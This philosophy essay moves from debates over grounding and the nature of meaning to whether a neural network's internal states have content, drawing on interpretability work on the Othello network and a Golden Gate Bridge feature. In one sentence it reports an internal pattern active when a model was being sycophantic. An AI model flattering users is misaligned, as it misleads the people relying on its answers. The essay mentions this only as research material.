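Greenberg appeals to the nature of a kind to explain why certain facts make something belong to that kind. One could then ask what explains the facts about natures.

In *The Possibility of Physicalism* (2014), Dasgupta argued that nothing explains facts about what it is to be a certain kind of thing, because they are not the kind of fact that can have an explanation. Theodore Sider discusses this view in *Ground grounded* (2020), using the example of New York. Let Q be the complicated physical fact in virtue of which New York is a city. On Dasgupta's view, Q is enough to make New York a city because of what it is to be a city, and the fact about what it is to be a city is "autonomous", meaning that it isn't apt to have a ground. Dasgupta compares such facts to definitions in mathematics, since it would be confused to ask for a proof of a definition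 from the axioms. He also compares them to mathematical truths, which don't have causes. It makes sense to ask what caused the universe to begin as it did, even if nothing did, but it doesn't seem to make sense to ask what causes 7 + 5 to be 12.

This view works for water. If being water is being H2O, we can dismiss the question of why that is so without arguing that identities are trivial. The view would also let theories of meaning dismiss the parallel question, but only if they say what meaning is. A theorist who merely lists the facts that fix meaning still has to explain why they do. Horwich could claim that the meaning of each word has its own autonomous nature, but he would then have as many autonomous facts as there are meanings, and no explanation of why they are alike.

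Sider thinks that even facts about natures need grounds. He relies on a principle he calls Purity, according to which a fact without a ground can involve only fundamental concepts. If nothing grounded the fact that Q makes New York a city, the concept of a city would appear in a fundamental fact about the universe. In his metaphor, God shouldn't have needed to decree anything about cities when creating the world. A fact about the nature of cities also involves the concept of a city, so it needs a ground too.

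He also finds Dasgupta's comparisons unconvincing. Nobody can prove a definition from the axioms because logicians have stipulated that only sentences of a certain language count as theorems, and the definition isn't a sentence of that language. But no one has placed a similar limit on asking what makes something so. Sider has the same objection to the principles that Schaffer uses to link atoms to molecules, since these also involve non-fundamental concepts and are supposed to have no grounds.

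If Purity is correct, the constitution of water also needs an explanation. The concept of water is presumably no more fundamental than the concept of a city, so something must ground the fact that being H2O makes the stuff in the glass water. The same goes for the fact that people's use of "+" makes it mean addition.

Karen Bennett and Louis deRosset propose that when one fact grounds another, the first also grounds the fact that it does so. A use theorist would be glad to accept this, because people's use of "+" would then explain why their use gives it its meaning. Sider objects that Q is only about particles, so it can't by itself account for a connection between particles and cities, just as a fact about Harry alone couldn't make it true that Harry met Sally.

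Sider lists several kinds of fact that might contribute to fixing meaning, including general patterns and facts about what is possible, which concepts are fundamental and how people use words, but he offers no formula of his own. These facts may combine in ways that nobody could write down. But nobody can say exactly which physical facts make New York a city either, and we don't conclude that no such facts exist.

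This helps Horwich. If Sider is right, something explains why people's use of "+" makes it mean addition. But the explanation condition requires that *we* be able to explain this, and Sider's argument doesn't suggest that we must be able to. Horwich could accept that there is an explanation and say that it is as far beyond us as the full physical explanation of why New York is a city. Greenberg could still object that even when we can't give the whole explanation, we can often say something useful about why certain facts make a thing what it is, as we can with regicide.

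The facts on Sider's list about how people use words seem particularly relevant to water. Putnam described the practice of using "water" for the same liquid as the local samples, and that practice may be part of what connects H2O with water. It wouldn't follow that water itself depends on language, as Sider points out in discussing tables. Facts about the word "water" might help to explain why being H2O makes something water without being part of what makes it water.

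For meaning, the corresponding facts would be about how people use the word "means". They would help explain why the use of "+" gives it its meaning, but someone could then ask why the use of "means" gives *that* word its meaning, and the answer would have to mention the use of "means" again. Sider considers a similar regress, in which each fact about what grounds what needs a further ground, and argues that it is harmless. New York is already a city because of Q, whether or not anyone has answered the later questions. A use theorist can say the same about "+", which would already mean addition because of how people use it. This would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who doubts that use can give any word a meaning, including "means".

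## Whether a machine's internal state has its content in virtue of its physical and causal profile

Kripke's sceptic lets Jones survey every fact about himself. In practice nobody can do that for a person, but engineers can come close for an artificial neural network, because the network is a long calculation that runs on their own computers. They can record every number in the calculation, repeat it with a different input, or change one number halfway through and see what comes out. Lewis set the problem of working out a man's beliefs and desires from the physical facts about him, and admitted it wasn't a real-life task. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks it is more of a real-life task for machines. If a state inside a network is about something because of its physical and causal profile, someone who has the whole profile should be well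 placed to explain why it is about that thing.

### The profile of a state

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and gives a probability to each word, or part of a word, that might come next. It turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which calculates new lists from the previous ones. The numbers produced during a particular calculation are *activations*. The calculation also uses a much larger set of fixed numbers, the *weights*, which training has adjusted little by little to improve the predictions. Here, an internal state is a pattern of activations.

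Researchers can find out what a machine's internal state correlates with and what happens when they change it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a pattern that a team at Anthropic found in one of its models, Claude 3 Sonnet. The pattern became active when text in any of several languages referred to the Golden Gate Bridge, and also when the input was a picture of the bridge. Only that bridge activated it most strongly. When the team forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, the model's answers kept returning to the bridge, and when asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

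Beckmann and Queloz also give a sceptic's reason to hesitate before saying, as is natural, that this pattern is about the bridge. A network that predicts text well has to compress it, and efficient compression requires internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Researchers should therefore expect any network that predicts well enough to have a state that correlates with the bridge, whether or not that state is *about* anything.

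### What might give it content

Chalmers sorts most existing theories by two principles. On an *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. Neuroscientists rely on this when they say that a neuron represents an edge because it fires when an edge is in view. On a *use* principle, a state represents X if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at X. Engineers rely on this when they amplify a state to see what topic appears in the model's output. Chalmers reports a widespread belief that neither principle is enough. The information principle works well for perception but less well for concepts such as addition or democracy, and the use principle often leaves the content indeterminate, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

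The Anthropic team found a pattern that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so this pattern may be more like a character trait than a thought.

Beckmann and Queloz report two attempts to say what else a state needs in order to have content. Yetman and Williams hold that a state represents X only if it helps cause behaviour related to X and the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success. Mollo and Millière point out that training is a kind of selection, so it can give states functions and allow for error, much as natural selection does on biological theories of content.

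Four 2026 papers, by Timo Freiesleben, Colin Klein, Nina Poth and Annika Schuster, and Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, belong to the same debate. Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) cite all four in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, and list the candidates that this literature offers for what makes a state represent something. These include information, use, functional role, the possibility of misrepresentation, and *structural correspondence*, in which the parts of a representation stand in the same pattern of relations as the parts of the thing it represents, as on a map. Giunti and Garavaglia separate three tasks: assigning interpretations to a network's states systematically, asking whether the states really stand for those things, and asking what makes them do so. Their own theory is about the first task, and they say that carrying it out doesn't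 explain why a state has one content rather than another.

In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever ask what makes one account of reference the right one for a given system. Philosophers have several such accounts, most of them developed with people in mind. The question becomes pressing when, for example, an information-based account gives a state one content and a use-based account gives it another. Further measurements of the state won't settle which is right, because both accounts can accommodate them all.

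Jumbly Grindrod suggests that for language models we should start from theories of linguistic content, not mental content. Putnam could use "elm" to talk about elms by joining a practice that other people maintained. In *Large Language Models and Linguistic Intentionality* (2024), Grindrod argues that a model's outputs may be meaningful in a similar way, through their dependence on an existing language, even if the model doesn't meet the conditions for having thoughts. Chalmers similarly remarks that language models arguably inherit the meanings of the languages they use. This may well be right about outputs, but it helps less with internal states, because no community has a practice of using a pattern of activations to stand for a bridge.

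### The Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a much simpler case, the board game Othello, in which they could know exactly what there was to represent. Two players take turns placing discs of their own colour on a board of 64 squares, four of which are filled at the start. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

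Li and colleagues trained a small network to continue lists of Othello moves, such as "E3, D3, C4". Its vocabulary was the names of the 60 squares that are empty at the start of the game. The training data were 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random, with no rules or boards included. The network's most probable next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and 0.01% of the time after. A second network, trained on a much smaller set of championship games between people, chose an illegal move about 5% of the time.

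To test whether the network had memorised the lists, Li and colleagues trained it again without the games that began with one particular opening move, a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%, although the test games were new to the network.

They then used probes to look for the board in the network's activations. A *probe* is a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, in this case whether a given square is black, white or empty. A linear probe can only multiply the activations by fixed numbers and add the results. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong, hardly better than the figure of about 27% for an untrained network. Non-linear probes, which can do more calculation of their own, got only 1.7% wrong.

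*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a non-linear probe might be computing the board itself rather than reading it from the network. The test on the untrained network partly answers this worry. Non-linear probes got about 25% of the squares wrong there, so they evidently couldn't work out the board from just any traces of the moves. But a probe can also pick up information that the network doesn't use in its predictions.

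Li and colleagues therefore took a game in progress, changed the network's activations until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, and let the calculation continue. If the new position had nine legal moves, for example, they compared these with the network's nine most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed. Over 1,000 cases, the average was 0.12 errors. The unedited predictions would have averaged 2.68 errors against the new positions. In another 1,000 cases, where no legal game could reach the new position, the average was 0.06.

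A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had failed because they were using the wrong labels. Probes that classified each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" got almost every square right. Nanda and colleagues could also change the network's predictions just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, with one list for each label on each square.

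| | Labels | Lowest probe error | Errors per case without an edit | Errors per case after changing a disc's colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, non-linear probe | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Nanda and colleagues, linear probe | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% | 2.72 | 0.10 |

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu explain that the new labels fit better because telling which moves are legal requires knowing only which discs belong to the player and which to the opponent. "Mine" is still a loose label, since the network predicts the moves of both players in turn and is neither of them. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg use the more neutral labels "current" and "opponent" in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026).

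Most researchers now describe the network's calculation as having two stages. As *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises it, the network first updates a model of the board and then uses the model to predict legal moves. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), Millière and Buckner take the edits to confirm that the states play a causal role. But the two-stage account is incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of a game the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one in which a probe could recover the whole board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder method may be enough. Edits to the board model still worked this late in the game, which suggests that the network uses several methods at the same time.

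### Whether the better explanation picks one reading

Under the rules of Othello, the list of moves determines the position. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) connects the two through a convention for which word names which square and a rule for updating the board after each move. So any state of the network that correlates with "this disc belongs to the player about to move" correlates just as well with "the moves so far have a certain pattern". The network receives only moves, and in that sense everything in it is a response to patterns of moves.

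If what gives a state its content need only explain behaviour, as Horwich supposes for words, we can ask which interpretation of the state better explains the network's predictions. The answer differs from one state to another.

In Othello, discs change colour but never leave the board, so apart from the four central squares, a square is occupied if and only if its name has already appeared in the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the network's activation pattern for "empty" was close to the opposite of the pattern its first layer uses to pass on that a move has been played (the average similarity was −0.86, on a scale from 1 to −1). They concluded that the "empty" pattern encodes "not played". This seems right, or at least as good as "empty", because it explains the same predictions and is no more complicated.

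Colour is different, because whether a disc belongs to the player about to move depends on every capture since it was placed. Some pattern in the list of moves corresponds to this, but the only manageable way to describe the pattern is as the lists that leave a disc belonging to that player on E6. Describing it without mentioning the board position would require listing an astronomical number of games, and would not explain why the network responded to all of them alike.

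The edits support the same reading. When Li and colleagues edited the network's state to correspond to a position that no legal game can reach, the network predicted moves that would be legal from that position. The edited state as a whole doesn't match any legal list of moves. Reading the state as being about the position explains the result simply.

A further test uses the fact that players can reach the same position by different moves. If the network's states are about the position rather than the moves, it should make the same predictions whichever moves led there. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports what Vafa and colleagues found when they compared the two kinds of network. The network trained on championship games might predict a next move after one opening and rule it out after another, even though the board was the same. When the researchers replaced even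 a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it then produced were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. The position therefore explains its predictions much better than it explains those of the championship network, which is good evidence that the choice of reading isn't just a matter of taste. The two networks had the same design, and probes could recover much of the board from both (with an error of 9.4% at best for the championship network).

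The network can respond only to moves and still represent the position, just as a person who sees a table responds only to light on her retina but forms a belief about the table. One reason we take her belief to be about the table is that she can recognise it from many angles, and the table is what all those patterns of light have in common. Similarly, when many lists of moves lead to the same predictions, the position is what the lists have in common. This argument doesn't help with "occupied", since every list that leaves a disc on E6 also includes "E6".

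In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of the game that separate some of these readings. In one variant, players remove trapped discs instead of turning them over, so a played square can become empty again. Probes could still recover which squares were empty, so a network trained on this game must encode something more than "not played". They also trained a single network on both this variant and ordinary Othello, and found that probes for one game could be used to edit the board of the other almost as effectively as that game's own probes. This suggests that a network trained on both games might have a state for "empty" that a network trained only on ordinary Othello lacks, but the results cover colours and empty squares together, so they don't establish this for "empty" alone.

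In another variant, only the outermost trapped discs change colour. The same list of moves can be legal in both games and leave different boards. A network trained on both games has to allow for either, and Chawla and colleagues located a small part of its calculation that represents which game is more likely. They edited that part while giving the network lists that were legal in both games. Of the probability the network gave to next moves legal in exactly one game, 48% went to ordinary Othello's moves without the edit. This share rose to 68% when they edited in one direction and fell to 1% when they edited in the other. The lists of moves were the same throughout, so the best explanation of the difference has to mention the rules as well.

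### What the explanation leaves open

For the colours of discs, the evidence so far favours the view that the machine's states represent positions rather than patterns of moves, but it doesn't favour the view that they represent physical discs. The program that produced the 20 million random games put no discs on any board, so if the states were literally about discs, nearly everything they represented during training would have been false. It is more charitable to read them as about positions in a game, which exist even when two people play blindfold.

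Even this may be too specific. Chawla and colleagues trained a network on two versions of Othello that were identical except that one scrambled the words naming the squares. The network's states for the two versions had the same structure and differed only by a rotation, like two copies of a map printed at different angles. A network trained on a puzzle about coloured lights that switched on and off according to the same rules could have the same states and make the same predictions. Explaining the predictions requires 64 items with three possible values each, and rules for changing them, but the items don't have to be squares.

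In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) see their results as an answer to people who say that a system trained only on symbols can't connect them with anything. They trained seven language models on Othello and tried to map the states of one onto those of another, in some cases without being told which states corresponded. The states matched with an accuracy of up to 99%. They conclude that a network trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. But this method compares networks with one another. It shows that they share a structure, which would also be true if all of them had learned the puzzle about lights.

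Horwich's theory leads to a similar conclusion. We could use it to work out which network states share a content. But to say what that content is, we would need a word of ours with the same role, and there probably isn't one. People's use of "black disc" depends partly on looking at discs and picking them up, and the network's state has no connections of that kind. If meaning depends on the whole regularity that explains a word's use, then "this disc belongs to the player about to move" is at best a rough translation of the state.

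### What is missing when every causal fact is in

A complete file on the network would give its activations for every possible list of moves, the result of every possible edit, and its full training history. With enough time, someone could use the file to work out what the network would do in any circumstances. Greenberg's principle implies that the nature of content should help explain why such facts fix a state's content, just as the nature of water helps explain why facts about particles fix the facts about water.

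The file on the network doesn't settle what would count as a mistake. Cao and colleagues found that late in a game the network assigns as much as 7% of its probability to illegal moves. These look like errors, but its predictions also fit perfectly some other set of rules that nobody has written down, just as Jones's answers fit quus. Training seems to supply a standard for the predictions, since it adjusted the weights whenever the predictions differed from the recorded games. But it never compared the internal states with anything. They acquired whatever functions they have by contributing to good predictions, and in every training game the state for E6 contributed equally well whether it is described as a response to the position or as a response to the moves. The frog's history similarly doesn't settle the choice between flies and food.

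The choice would matter if two people played the variant in which only the outermost trapped discs change colour, and someone typed their moves into a network trained on ordinary Othello. Suppose the moves are all legal in both games, and after some captures a disc on the table is black, but the network's state is the one that goes with white. The state is false if it is about the disc on the table, but true if it is about the position these moves would produce in ordinary Othello, or about the pattern of moves. A theorist who counts only the correlations that held during training may disagree about the state's content with one who counts the network's present surroundings. Cappelen and Dever's question is which theorist is right about this system, and a complete list of the causal facts about the case would not include the answer.

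Putnam's Twin Earth raises the same problem for "water", and Chalmers suggests several ways of dealing with it. We can include facts about the environment when we interpret a machine, or we can consider only its *narrow* content, which depends only on what is inside it. For a person, the narrow content of "water" might be "the clear liquid around here". For the Othello network, it would presumably be the bare structure. These are sensible policies for an engineer deciding which content to report, but a theorist who wants to know what makes one report correct still has to explain what having a content is.

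It is especially hard to tell on causal grounds whether a network's state is about the position or the moves, because the position seems to consist in the moves. In a blindfold game, only the moves the players have made and the rules they have agreed on make E6 black. This is a fact about constitution, like the fact that water is H2O. Yet a person can think about water without thinking about H2O. If a network's state can likewise be about the position without being about the moves, something more than correlation must explain this, and the explanation can't be that the position affects the network in some way that the moves don't.

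One can avoid the demand for an explanation by definition. Chalmers proposes that researchers speak of *generalised* propositional attitudes, which include beliefs and desires but also the states of much simpler systems. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. If we define such attitudes in physical and functional terms, he thinks there may be no gap between them and the computational facts. A state would represent a position simply because it carried the right information and had the right effects, and nobody would need to explain why that was enough.

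Defining content this way is a good way to get on with the research, but it leaves open whether people have content in the same sense when they think about Othello. Perhaps a person's thought and a network's state are both cases of the same kind of thing. Or perhaps "content" is like "jade", which names two different minerals, and the engineers have precisely described only one of the things the word covers. A definition can't settle this question, because people were already talking about content before anyone defined it.

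### Whether there is any content to explain

Some people think this inquiry starts from a mistake. They hold what Beckmann and Queloz call the deflationary view, that a language model has only learned which words tend to follow which and has no grasp of anything the words are about. The Othello results count against a simple version of this view, because a table of which moves tend to follow which wouldn't contain a state that one could edit to produce legal moves in an impossible position. But someone can still hold a more careful version, accepting that the network computes the position and denying that the state is *about* the position, as tree rings correlate with a tree's age without being about it. Giunti and Garavaglia mention a similar warning from Phillip Kieval, who argues that the success of "representation learning" (the engineers' term for training networks to find useful patterns)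 isn't by itself a reason to accept a philosophical theory of representations.

There is also evidence that people attribute thoughts far too easily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall an experiment in which people watched a film of moving triangles and circles and described it as a story of pursuit and escape. In the 1960s, users of a very simple chat program, ELIZA, credited it with understanding. Cappelen and Dever reply that this impression soon disappears when people talk to ELIZA, but not when they talk to a modern language model. Freire and colleagues answer that a more convincing performance might just strengthen the illusion. Nobody has a conversation with the Othello network, so fluent conversation can't mislead anyone about it. But researchers say that it has "beliefs" about which squares are "mine", and a critic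 can fairly ask how much of that content the researchers are supplying.

The critic's best argument is that the file on the network makes no reference to content. The weights and activations are enough to predict everything the network does, so it isn't clear what content would add. Chalmers agrees that such an explanation is possible in principle, but he thinks it would be very hard for people to understand, wouldn't tell us *why* the system acted as it did, and would miss generalisations. For example, a thousand edits to different activations changed the outputs in a thousand different ways, but in each case the new predictions were the legal moves in the new position, and that is a fact about the network regardless of who describes it.

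The critic can accept this and say that it shows only that the states correspond to positions, as tree rings correspond to years. But a tree makes no use of its rings, while the network's later layers do use these states, and use them successfully because of the correspondence. Many philosophers would say that this is most of what it takes for a state to have content. Without an account of what content is, neither side can show whether anything more is needed.

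But the critic can't argue only from the lack of such an account. Nobody has one for human thoughts either, and few people conclude that human thoughts aren't about anything. Anyone who denies content to the network but not to people has to point to a relevant difference between them. One candidate is that the network has no eyes or hands. On some causal theories, that would be a good reason to deny that any of its states is about discs. It is a weaker reason to deny that its states are about positions, since a person who learned Othello entirely by correspondence could surely think about those.

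Chalmers mentions consciousness among the things that people have said a system needs before it can have beliefs. He treats it as a separate and harder problem, because he sees a much wider gap between computational facts and consciousness than between computational facts and attitudes. No probe or edit described here bears on whether there is anything it is like to be the network, and the question about content does not obviously depend on that. On Papineau's view, an unspoken belief has content even though there is nothing it is like to have it. A critic who thinks that only conscious beings can have such beliefs needs a further argument to connect consciousness to content.
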